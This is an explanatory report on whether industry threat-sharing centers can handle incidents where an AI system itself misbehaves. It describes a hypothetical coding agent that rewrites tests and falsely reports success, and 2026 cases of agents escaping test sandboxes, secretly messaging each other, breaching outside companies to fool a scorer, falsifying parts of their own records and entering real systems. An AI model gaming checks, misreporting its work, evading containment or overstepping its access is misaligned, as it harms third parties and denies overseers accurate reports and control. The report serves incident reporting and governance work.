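# Adapting Threat-Sharing Institutions to Incidents Where the AI System Itself Misbehaves

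## How threat-sharing bodies work and what they assume

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a membership organization, usually for one industry, that collects and circulates security warnings. Banks, water utilities, telephone companies and American state and local governments each have one. When criminals attack one member, its staff report what they saw, and the other members can prepare before the same criminals reach them. The arrangement is more than 25 years old and has acquired labels, data formats and some legal protections.

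Companies that build and run AI systems now have a different kind of event to report: the misbehavior incident, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user without an outside attacker directing it. A model might deceive the people who supervise it, cheat on a task, or take an action that nobody authorized. Other companies that run the same model would want to know. Nobody designed ISACs for such incidents, and whether these bodies can handle them depends a good deal on the details of how they work.

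### Origins, members and money

ISACs go back to Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Clinton signed in May 1998. It dealt with critical infrastructure, the systems that the economy and government cannot do without, such as electric power, banking, telecommunications and water. In its white paper on the directive, the Clinton Administration (1998) acknowledged that equipment failure, human error and bad weather threatened these systems, but it set a goal only of being able to protect them from "intentional acts" within five years.

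The administration wanted companies to take part voluntarily and hoped to avoid new regulation. It therefore encouraged industry to create a center that would gather information from companies, analyze it, remove sensitive details and pass it on to other companies and to a new warning center at the FBI. It suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a model. The industry center would have technical expertise and keep baseline statistics, but would have no regulatory or police function. The administration left the rest of the design to the private sector.

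Individual industries then founded their own centers. Financial firms set theirs up in October 1999, and the telecommunications industry followed in January 2000. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2004) identified 15 centers as of April 2004. The National Council of ISACs, which coordinates them, now has 28 member organizations. Most ISACs are private bodies under nonprofit management, and their members govern them, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight*.

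Membership rules vary by sector. FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, which have governed the financial services center since 2022, restrict full membership to regulated financial firms and their trade associations. Sellers of cybersecurity products can take part on more limited terms, and American community banks and credit unions with assets under $1 billion can sign up to receive only critical notices. Regulators and supervisors may not use the members' channels, presumably because banks describe break-ins more frankly when their examiners aren't reading. The exception is specifically authorized staff who need the information, for instance to protect their own agency's systems.

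In 2004 GAO found that ISACs were funded by membership fees, trade association sponsorship, federal grants and work donated by members. How a center is funded determines who receives its warnings. For more than 20 years, federal subsidies gave state and local governments free membership in their own center, the Multi-State ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security canceled the funding in 2025, and the center began to charge. Membership fell roughly 70%, from 18,574 organizations to 5,618 by mid-June 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost access as a result. The center's management maintains that its intelligence is as good as before, but organizations that lost access, such as school districts, no longer receive it.

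An ISAC's analysts check what members send in, compare it with earlier reports, and write it up as anything from a short technical alert to a long assessment of a criminal group. At FS-ISAC, they also brief members on regular regional calls, where participants discuss how high to set the sector's threat level. Some centers also collect data directly. The Multi-State ISAC receives readings from roughly 400,000 security programs on members' computers and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors, so much of its data arrives without anyone deciding to report it.

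### One warning from start to finish

Suppose an employee at a bank opens an email attachment and malicious software installs itself. The bank's security team notices the computer contacting an unfamiliar internet address, which the attackers are using to send it instructions. That address is an indicator, a technical sign of an attack that others can search for. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US standards agency NIST, gives other examples, such as a suspicious domain name, the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, and the subject line of a fraudulent email.

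The team logs in to FS-ISAC's member platform and submits the address with a short account of what happened. Software confirms that the submission comes from a member, extracts the address and looks it up in commercial databases and past reports. An analyst assesses the result and prepares an alert, which omits the bank's name unless the bank has expressly agreed to its inclusion.

Anonymity encourages reporting, but Johnson and colleagues point out that recipients may have less confidence in an unnamed source. Recipients may also be unable to tell whether two matching reports come from two independent victims or from one victim reporting twice.

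The alert also carries a label that tells recipients how far they may pass it on. The labels come from the Traffic Light Protocol, which incident responders had used informally for years before their international association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), published a formal version in August 2016. The second version followed in August 2022, according to CISA's *TLP 2.0 User Guide* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels:

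- **TLP:RED** is for the individual recipients only, for example the people present at a meeting.
- **TLP:AMBER** allows recipients to tell colleagues and clients who need to know. A stricter variant, TLP:AMBER+STRICT, leaves out the clients.
- **TLP:GREEN** allows sharing within a wider community, such as all cybersecurity professionals, but not on public channels.
- **TLP:CLEAR** sets no limit.

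The source of the information chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to go further has to ask the source. FIRST stresses that this is no formal classification scheme and that the labels should have no effect on freedom-of-information law. Their force comes from trust or from contract. FS-ISAC binds its members to them through its rules and treats anything without a label as AMBER. (It also keeps the older name WHITE for what FIRST now calls CLEAR.)

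Many recipients never read the alert because their software processes it automatically. STIX is a standard machine-readable language for describing cyber threats, and a companion protocol, TAXII, transmits STIX records between organizations. The standards body OASIS (2021) approved the current versions of both in June 2021, building on specifications from the Department of Homeland Security. A STIX record can link the bank's malicious address to the software that contacts it, the technique involved and the group behind the attack. According to OASIS's *Introduction to Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX)*, this automation can put a defense in place in seconds, where people would take hours or days.

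Other banks then add the address to their firewalls' block lists and search old logs to see whether any of their own computers have contacted it. The attackers have to spend money finding a new address and perhaps new methods. Johnson and colleagues cite the security expert Tony Sager's slogan that one organization's detection should become "another's prevention", which is almost literally what happens here.

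### What the procedure takes for granted

In a hypothetical case, an AI developer sells a coding agent that writes and tests software with little supervision. A payroll company uses it to repair a program that miscalculates overtime. The agent does not find the fault. It rewrites the automated test so that any result passes, then reports that the repair is complete. Weeks later, employees complain about their pay. The developer checks its records and finds that the agent has done the same thing for other customers.

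Rewriting the test is specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal measure of a task while defeating its purpose. The false report is deception, which here means any conduct by a model that gives people a false picture of what it did, with or without anything like human intent. The developer wants to warn others, but if it did so the way the bank did, it would have problems at every step, because the bank's procedure rests on five assumptions that do not hold here.

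Threat-sharing bodies assume that the adversary is an outsider. The assumption goes back to the "intentional acts" of 1998 and still shapes their vocabulary. The guide by Johnson and colleagues formally defines a threat broadly, as any event that could do harm through, among other things, the unauthorized modification of information, and this could be stretched to cover the coding agent. But the guide defines indicators as signs of an attack, and "tactics, techniques, and procedures" as the behavior of an actor. The sample STIX record from OASIS centers on a threat actor named "Adversary Bravo". In the payroll case, there is no intruder to describe, because the developer built the agent and the customer installed it and gave it permission to edit the files. The nearest comparison would be a dishonest employee, though the agent works for every customer at once.

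The procedure also treats the reporter as a victim. The bank admits, at worst, that somebody got past its defenses. The developer would be admitting that its own product misled customers, to an audience of competitors and possibly some of those customers. Leaving its name off the alert would hardly help, since few companies sell such agents and a useful description would identify the product. Legal protections written for victims may not cover the developer either. The most awkward problem is that the source controls the information. FS-ISAC gives nothing from a member to its government partners without that member's explicit permission, and under the Traffic Light Protocol the source decides who else may receive it. This is fair when the source is a victim, but when the source is the developer, the company with the most to lose from publicity decides whether the people who rely on the product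 find out.

The content of the warning also differs. The bank could send an indicator such as a malicious address, which is useful to others because it is the same on every network. Johnson and colleagues want indicators to be specific enough that recipients can detect a threat with few false alarms. The coding agent leaves no such trace, because it opens the same files and contacts the same servers when it works properly. Searching for cases where it changed a test and the program together would raise false alarms, since programmers often have legitimate reasons to do that. Recipients need a written account of which version of the model was at fault, what kind of task set the behavior off, what the altered test looked like, and how to check work they have already accepted. ISACs do circulate such accounts. FS-ISAC, for example, invites members to submit lessons learned from past incidents.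 But a firewall cannot use them, so most of the speed that STIX and TAXII were meant to bring is lost.

Threat-sharing bodies also assume that their members face the same attackers. Johnson and colleagues argue that sharing within one industry works well because its members often face attackers who use common methods against the same types of systems. A bank gains little when thieves rob its rival, and it may be next. It is much less clear that AI developers share a threat in this way. The coding agent's fault may come from the way one company trained one model, in which case a competitor that hears of it learns nothing about its own product but can use the fault to win customers. The payroll company, a hospital and a bank that all run the agent do have a common problem because they share a supplier, but they belong to different ISACs or to none. That supplier could not become a full member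 of FS-ISAC, and even the security vendors that do participate have no access to the platform that carries the alerts, so the one company able to repair the agent might not see the warning.

Finally, threat-sharing bodies assume that members can respond to a threat by blocking it. Blocking the attackers' address costs the other banks almost nothing, since they have no business with it. The payroll company, however, bought the coding agent to do work it wanted done. It can stop using the agent, forbid it to touch the tests, or have people recheck everything it has delivered, but each option costs money, and only the developer can make a lasting repair. Competition law is another obstacle. FS-ISAC's antitrust rules forbid staff and members to use its forums to recommend a coordinated boycott of any company or product, and they leave purchasing decisions to each member. An alert about a criminal's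 server wouldn't raise this problem, but one advising members to withdraw a named supplier's agent comes close to recommending a boycott.

These are habits more than fixed rules, and ISACs do depart from them. The National Council of ISACs describes its members' remit as "all-hazards", and the Clinton Administration listed "anomalies" among what companies might share. FS-ISAC accepts reports of physical incidents and of software vulnerabilities that are not yet public. Vulnerability reports are the most similar to the payroll case. In both, a product is defective, the warning describes the defect, and the manufacturer has to correct it for the problem to be truly fixed. But people report a vulnerability because an attacker might exploit it, whereas the coding agent did its damage without any attacker.

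### Attacks on AI, misuse of AI, and misbehavior

Discussions of "AI threats" and "AI security" often merge three things that a reporting scheme has to keep apart.

- **An attack on AI** has the AI system as its target. Somebody steals a model, corrupts the data that its developer trains it on, or feeds it inputs crafted to make it malfunction.
- **Misuse of AI** has the AI system as its tool. Somebody uses a model to write fraudulent emails or malicious software, and the model does what that person asks.
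- **Misbehavior** is the payroll case. The AI system itself acts against the intentions of its developer or user, and no outside attacker directs it.

A workable way to tell misbehavior by an AI system from an attack or misuse is to ask whether any person wanted the harmful act, as someone does in the latter two cases. Finding out may take some investigation. For example, an agent that sends confidential files to a stranger may seem to be misbehaving until someone discovers that the stranger hid an instruction in a web page the agent read, which makes the incident an attack.

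The answer can also differ between the parties to an incident. Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's network without anyone instructing it to. For the agent's developer, this is a misbehavior incident. The company that was broken into is an affected third party, harmed without having built or deployed the system, and it sees an ordinary intrusion. It has an address to block and good reason to report as a victim, so the existing procedure serves it fairly well.

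Most AI threat sharing so far concerns attacks and misuse. IT-ISAC, the ISAC for the information technology industry, has dedicated forums for AI-related threats. When the US government proposed a separate center for AI in July 2025, IT-ISAC objected that existing ISACs could do the job. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is "just one of many tools in an attacker's arsenal" and that nobody sets up an ISAC for each tool. That argument is strong for misuse, but it does not address incidents without an attacker. The government's plans don't seem to address them either. Cybersecurity Dive's examples of what the new center would likely cover were sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models.

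For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among all the measures they considered. The paper recommends that companies work together against mostly familiar threats: intrusion by foreign states, theft of models, corrupted training data, insiders and misuse. It also recommends sharing failures peculiar to AI and near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. *AI Security Priorities* acknowledges that "misalignment incidents", its term for roughly what misbehavior means here, fall largely outside existing plans for incident response, with no clear way to detect them, trace their cause or fix them. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security testing or tools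 for supervising agents, which gives them a commercial interest in finding such gaps. The gap is still real, and it appears in the paper's own scheme, which sorts AI incidents by whether the AI system was the target, the attacker's tool, or a component of the affected infrastructure. The coding agent would fit only in the last category, as a component of the payroll company's systems, although it also caused the incident.

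## Recent incidents that a reporting scheme must handle

The payroll company and its coding agent are hypothetical, but several AI developers had real incidents of this kind to report in the summer and autumn of 2026. Most happened during internal deployment, which means a developer's own use of a model, including testing, before or without public release. Agents under test got onto the internet and entered the systems of organizations unconnected to the tests. The developers had no common procedure for telling those organizations. One victim discovered the break-in on its own and announced it. Others heard months later, after the developer reviewed old records. In one case, outside researchers worked out the likely source from traces the agents had left in public.

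### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it never meant to release, could break into computer systems. It ran the models as agents on a set of exercises called ExploitGym, in closed environments and without some of the usual safeguards, so the results would reflect what the models could really do.

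According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out of their closed environments and reached the internet on July 8 through flaws in an internal service that supplied their software packages. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between July 11 and July 13, they used these credentials together with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems to run commands on 41 of its production servers, collect production credentials and download four private code repositories.

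The agents did all this to pass a test. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' records on OpenAI's premises. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to leave each other messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. Within hours they knew how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. They went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

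Specification gaming led to unauthorized action, and some agents were also deceptive. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. (A transcript is the stored record of a model's inputs, outputs, tool use and, where the developer keeps it, reasoning.) The falsifications were small, and whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to trick the scorer, not human readers. They still complicate the design of a reporting scheme, because transcripts are the main evidence developers have for their reports.

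OpenAI had earlier warnings. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other on the package service. Around May 26 an internal team noticed this, as well as internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 4 the agents' traffic knocked the service out, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the gaps it knew about and resumed cyber tests on July 7. A day later agents had a new message board and internet access again.

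At the time, these events probably looked like near misses. On July 6, within a day of the discovery, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the package software, about the flaw that the agents had exploited. This is the only outside report that OpenAI records from those weeks, and it was the kind of vulnerability report that software companies have sent each other for decades. There was no equally familiar way to report that agents were cooperating to get around their restrictions. Even inside the company, the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

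The victim went public first, and the rest followed over six weeks:

- July 16: Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident.
- July 17: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.
- July 19: A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about agents in further test runs, which were attacking the company's own research systems. Nobody yet saw a connection with Hugging Face.
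- July 20: OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with another company, and got in touch again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its own evidence contained the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.
- July 21: OpenAI stated publicly that its models were responsible.
- July 29: Hugging Face published a technical post-mortem.
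- August 5: OpenAI staff described the agents' message board at Black Hat, a security conference.
- August 26: OpenAI published its technical report, and Wijk and colleagues published theirs.

iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* gives much the same picture from unnamed people familiar with the investigation, who said that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew of it.

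On July 20, two companies used ordinary threat sharing to establish whose agents were involved. They compared credentials, an account and a server name, and found that they matched. The indicators did not show why the agents had behaved as they did. The match came nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, which was quick compared with the other cases, partly because the victim had noticed the activity and said so publicly.

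OpenAI also dealt with other companies whose services the agents had used. It names JFrog and the cloud provider Modal, where a customer had left an application open to the internet, but refers to the company that hosted the storage account only as "Organization 1". OpenAI also reported the incident to the European Union's AI Office. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that the office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, though it remains unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report at all.

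The public accounts have gaps too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI left out the prompt it gave the agents, any code, and the real messages its staff had shown at Black Hat. Hugging Face's post-mortem was a few pages shorter but included lines of code and evidence from its systems. Wijk and colleagues looked mostly at July 7 to July 13 and did not cover the events of May or OpenAI's own response, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of the missed warnings.

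According to *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI at first saw the incident mainly as a cybersecurity breach, and only later as part of a wider pattern in which models used misaligned strategies to get through difficult tasks. A form designed for breaches would have covered the flaw and the stolen credentials, but OpenAI could have filled it in completely without mentioning impossible tasks or the scorer. A scheme limited to products on the market would also not have covered the model that did most of the damage.

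### One outside evaluator, several developers

Two days after OpenAI's announcement of July 21, Anthropic began searching old test records of its Claude models for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found six test runs, among 141,006 in which Claude could have reached the internet, where Claude entered real systems belonging to three organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

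All six runs used test environments from Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The exercise was to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two firms.

In four runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. It took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose credentials Claude then used. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke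 into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic halted its cyber tests on July 23, the day the review began. It had identified all three incidents by July 24, and on July 27 it sent notice to Irregular and the affected organizations. It reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed anything. It published its account on July 30, while still trying to reach the third. To protect the organizations, it withheld their names and nearly all the transcripts, but it promised to release one lightly redacted transcript.

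The victims could not have reported these incidents because they did not know about them. Anthropic went looking for such incidents because OpenAI, a competitor, had described its own failure in a public blog post. This is a strong argument for sharing misbehavior reports. It also partly answers the doubt about whether AI developers face a common threat, since the companies had different models but both tested dangerous skills in poorly sealed environments. No sharing body was involved, and Anthropic would not have been prompted to look if OpenAI had told only Hugging Face.

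Anthropic maintains that these incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told something false about where it was. This seems fair for most of what happened, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well. In all four of its runs, the model eventually recognized that the system was real, but that never led it to stop. Anthropic also concedes that the lengths Mythos 5 went to in publishing its package were not ideal behavior.

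Google had used Irregular too. In May its Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a similar exercise, in which the fictional target again shared a real company's name. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one system and reached the other two with credentials it found in a public repository. It stopped once it identified the companies as real. Irregular's spokesperson said the firm had notified all relevant developers in late July. The public found out on September 18, when Google confirmed a story in *The Wall Street Journal*.

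Google's account is much less detailed than Anthropic's. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said that the company had "ensured the three entities were made aware", but the remarks quoted in the press do not include a date. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that, according to Google, the companies suffered no damage and the behavior was not misalignment. If a scheme collected only what developers regard as misalignment, Google would have had nothing to submit, although its model had logged in to the systems of three outside companies.

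Models from Meta and OpenAI had been involved in similar breaches during Irregular's tests, so the evaluator could see the same fault across several competing customers and tell them all, much as an ISAC would. It could do so only because they had all hired it, and its warning did not oblige any of them to take further action. The public learned of Google's case nearly two months after the warning.

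### An email to a public inbox

Meanwhile, OpenAI was reviewing its old records and finding more incidents. On June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia), one of its internal agents was researching medical spending when it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The portal belongs to Services Australia, a government agency.

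Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what happened next through almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10, which was 29 days later and 84 days after the break-in, using an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. It explained that a model had used a "security vulnerability" to read portions of program files and settings and to create a small test file on the server. It had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, and it offered a briefing with supporting evidence.

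Services Australia checked that inbox once a day. Its cybersecurity team saw the email on the afternoon of Friday, September 11, almost 36 hours after it arrived. On Monday the team started to check whether the vulnerability was real, and the agency's security chief warned other executives of "a potential vulnerability". The team confirmed it on Tuesday, September 15. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by *The Guardian*, notes that the agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, the same day. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after OpenAI's email. Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until September 22. Earlier that month the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's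 chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles said Altman did not mention the matter.

OpenAI has apologized. It said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The government also lost time, but less than OpenAI did. The inbox alone is not to blame, since such inboxes are meant to receive vulnerability reports.

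This email also reported that somebody's agent had already used the weakness. But its wording led staff to treat it only as a report of a weakness, and they spent the first working days testing the portal.

### RubyGems and the backlog

On May 11 and 12, 2026, unknown accounts submitted more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, the public package registry for the Ruby programming language. The RubyGems team stopped new registrations for four days and removed over 500 malicious packages, and one of its security staff called the event a "major malicious attack". Security companies analyzed the packages and named the campaign GemStuffer, but they were puzzled about its purpose because the packages were fetching public documents from British local government websites.

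Four months later, outside researchers Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) argued in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that the accounts belonged to OpenAI's internal agents, which were looking things up for their tasks. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and a detection tool classed the code it checked as AI-written. Willison (2026), in a commentary with the same title, found it more convincing that the files and methods resembled those of agents that had been editing disused public wikis, and that OpenAI had confirmed those agents were its own.

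This is strong circumstantial evidence. But Kitts and colleagues had only the public packages and not the agents' reasoning, so they cannot tell why the agents chose this route or whether an attempt to steal users' access keys succeeded. By their account, OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible. Willison thought OpenAI either still could not find the attack in its logs or had found it and kept quiet, and that both possibilities were bad.

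Existing threat sharing worked more or less as designed in this case. The victim reported the incident within a day or so, specialists examined the packages, and the news spread. But everyone was looking for an attacker with a motive, and only the developer held the records that could have shown there was no such attacker. The flaw that the agents had tried to exploit went unpatched for more than two months, until RubyGems fixed it independently.

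On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites, at unlisted links. The users had not opted out of having their data used for training. OpenAI said it had worked with the hosting companies to remove most of the images and was still trying to remove the rest. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that the company had notified more than 100 organizations by September 26, including four Australian government bodies. Its review covered roughly 50 petabytes of material, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026), and OpenAI expected the work to take months.

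Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) gives a larger figure for a backlog across several companies, some of it involving government sites. That figure is hard to compare with the others. Mills reported that a person briefed on the matter had put OpenAI's count at about two dozen in mid-September, and OpenAI notifies organizations only about verified cases that meet its own disclosure criteria. Two dozen, a hundred and tens of thousands may all be accurate counts of different things. A body receiving the reports would need to know which of these things would be reported to it, at least so that it could decide how many people to hire.

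### Misbehavior in ordinary use

Outside the laboratories, the harm has mostly been smaller and the reporting patchier. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant asked to book gym classes had altered the booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice the next day, presenting the case as an example of risks it had already warned about.

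The customer who lost the place is an affected third party and had no obvious way of knowing that an AI system was the cause. Who should report such an incident is also uncertain. eSecurity Planet's *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member* cites a technology lawyer who thought that liability might fall on the user, the developer of the software directing the agent or the developer of the model, among others. The gym would also have had a reason to keep quiet, because its booking system had a weakness. The case became known because a journalist wrote about it.

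Two publications from 2026 take a more systematic approach. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, from May, covers 44 incidents. *Scheming in the wild* is based on publicly available material.

The method needs nobody's permission and picks up minor events that no company would announce. But it finds only what users notice and think worth posting, and they are least likely to notice successful deception. Without the developer's records, an outsider often can't tell misbehavior from an ordinary mistake or a confusing instruction. Such a study is better evidence that these events occur in everyday use than of how often they occur.

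### Delay, harm and recipients

A deadline that starts when a developer discovers an event can shorten only the time it takes to disclose the event, not the time it takes to discover it. Anthropic took up to almost four months to discover what had happened and three days to disclose it. OpenAI took about 55 days to discover the Medicare portal event and another 29 to disclose it.

| Case | First discoverer | Delay | Harm | Recipients |
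|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | 9 days from the first commands on its servers until OpenAI made the connection | Intrusion into 41 servers; loss of credentials and private code | Hugging Face, JFrog, other affected companies, the EU's AI Office, the public |
| Claude in Irregular's tests, from April 2026 | Anthropic, in a review of old runs | Up to almost four months, including 3 days after discovery | Intrusion at three organizations; access to credentials and production data | Irregular, PyPI, two of the three organizations by July 30, the public |
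| Gemini in Irregular's tests, May 2026 | Unclear; Irregular notified developers in late July | About two months until that notice; about four until public confirmation | Access to three companies' systems; no damage, according to Google | The three companies; the public, after press inquiries |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | 84 days, including 29 after OpenAI had documented it | Access to non-public data and program files; no evidence of access to patient records | Services Australia, through a public inbox |
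| RubyGems, May 2026 | RubyGems noticed the attack; outside researchers identified the likely source | Four months until the researchers' report | Four days without new registrations; attempted theft of access keys | The public, from the researchers; reportedly no earlier notice from OpenAI to RubyGems |
| Gym booking assistant, reported August 2026 | Unclear; ABC News made it public | Unclear | One customer's place on a waiting list | The public, through the press |

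## Defining and classifying misbehavior

A reporting scheme needs a rule for which events to include. The rule cannot be limited to cases of misalignment, because neither Google nor Anthropic saw its break-ins mainly as misalignment.

The broad definition of a misbehavior incident, based on what the developer or user intended, describes the subject well enough. To apply it, an engineer also needs to know whether someone must have been harmed and how much the reporter must know about why the system acted as it did.

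### Actual harm, near harm and no harm

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to actual harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out its definition, which covers any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. Under the accompanying notes, a company's financial loss counts as harm to property. Harm that arises while a system is still in development also counts, so intrusions during internal testing could qualify. The OECD classifies near misses, events that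 could plausibly have led to such harm but did not, as "AI hazards".

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harm involving AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Events are "alleged" because the editors record what public sources report and do not rule on whether it is true. A system is implicated if the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it.

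Suppose that in the payroll case an accountant notices the altered test before the wages go out and stops the payment. The OECD would call this a hazard because nobody lost money, while the database would call it an incident because someone outside the system prevented the harm. If the coding agent's own safety check had caught the altered test, the database would usually leave the case out, because its editors do not count cases where a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

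A warning scheme needs a category narrower than the OECD's "hazard" and broader than the database's "near harm." The OECD's hazards include features of a system's design, training and operating context, and every developer has many of those. In June and early July, OpenAI's staff and tools caught agents misusing the company's package service before anyone outside was harmed. Atherton and McGregor presumptively exclude errors that stay inside testing, which is sensible for an archive of public harm. But a warning scheme with the same rule would probably have excluded the OpenAI events, which preceded the Hugging Face intrusion.

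People will report what worries them, however a database defines an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that the AI Incident Database accumulated a backlog of submissions in its first two years that described a risk but no event. The editors now file these as "issues". It therefore seems better to accept such reports and label them.

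*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offers suitable labels. In a harm event, harm definitely occurred, while in a harm issue it did not but reasonably could have. A near miss is a harm issue in which the harm was imminent.

The labels are hard to apply, even with hindsight. An earlier CSET scheme had a field for whether an incident had caused harm or nearly caused it. In the AI Incident Database, people looking back at incidents labeled 41 as harm, 15 as near misses, and 44 as "unclear/unknown". A security engineer in the first hours of an incident lacks that hindsight and should not have to decide which label applies before reporting.

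Harm is therefore better treated as something to record about an incident than as a condition for admitting it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) separates the two in a similar way, listing the type of incident and the "level of risk materialization" as distinct choices in the design of a reporting system. (Where a law sets its own condition about harm, a voluntary scheme can collect more than the law demands but cannot replace it.)

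Neither definition singles out misbehavior. According to *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), the AI Incident Database's founders rejected "accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" because they wanted a word that also covered intended harm. Misuse therefore takes up much of the archive. In September 2026, four of five recent incidents on the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, involved people using AI to stalk, abuse or attack someone. In the fifth, an AI note-taker falsely recorded drug use in a patient's medical record.

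### What the existing schemes classify

Once an event is in the scheme, someone has to classify it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) argues that competing definitions cause friction because legal duties depend on them, whereas several taxonomies can coexist because they describe different aspects of the same event. Four taxonomies are worth testing on a case where an agent acts unprompted.

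MITRE ATLAS catalogs attackers' methods. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) write in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that it arose from the need to understand how adversaries may attack or exploit AI systems. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) groups techniques under 16 tactics, such as gaining initial access and stealing credentials, and each tactic's description begins with "the adversary".

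Much of what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face fits these tactics, and an analyst could describe it by replacing "the adversary" in ATLAS with "the agents". But the AI system was the intruder in this incident, and in ATLAS it is usually the target. The payroll case fits much less well because no tactic covers an agent that misreports its work to its user.

MITRE has extended ATLAS to cover agents, but the framework still focuses on attackers. In February, MITRE (2026) examined incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight, to identify the techniques "that adversaries rely on". The security company Zenity has helped MITRE add 14 techniques and subtechniques to ATLAS, including AI Agent Context Poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the text an agent works from.

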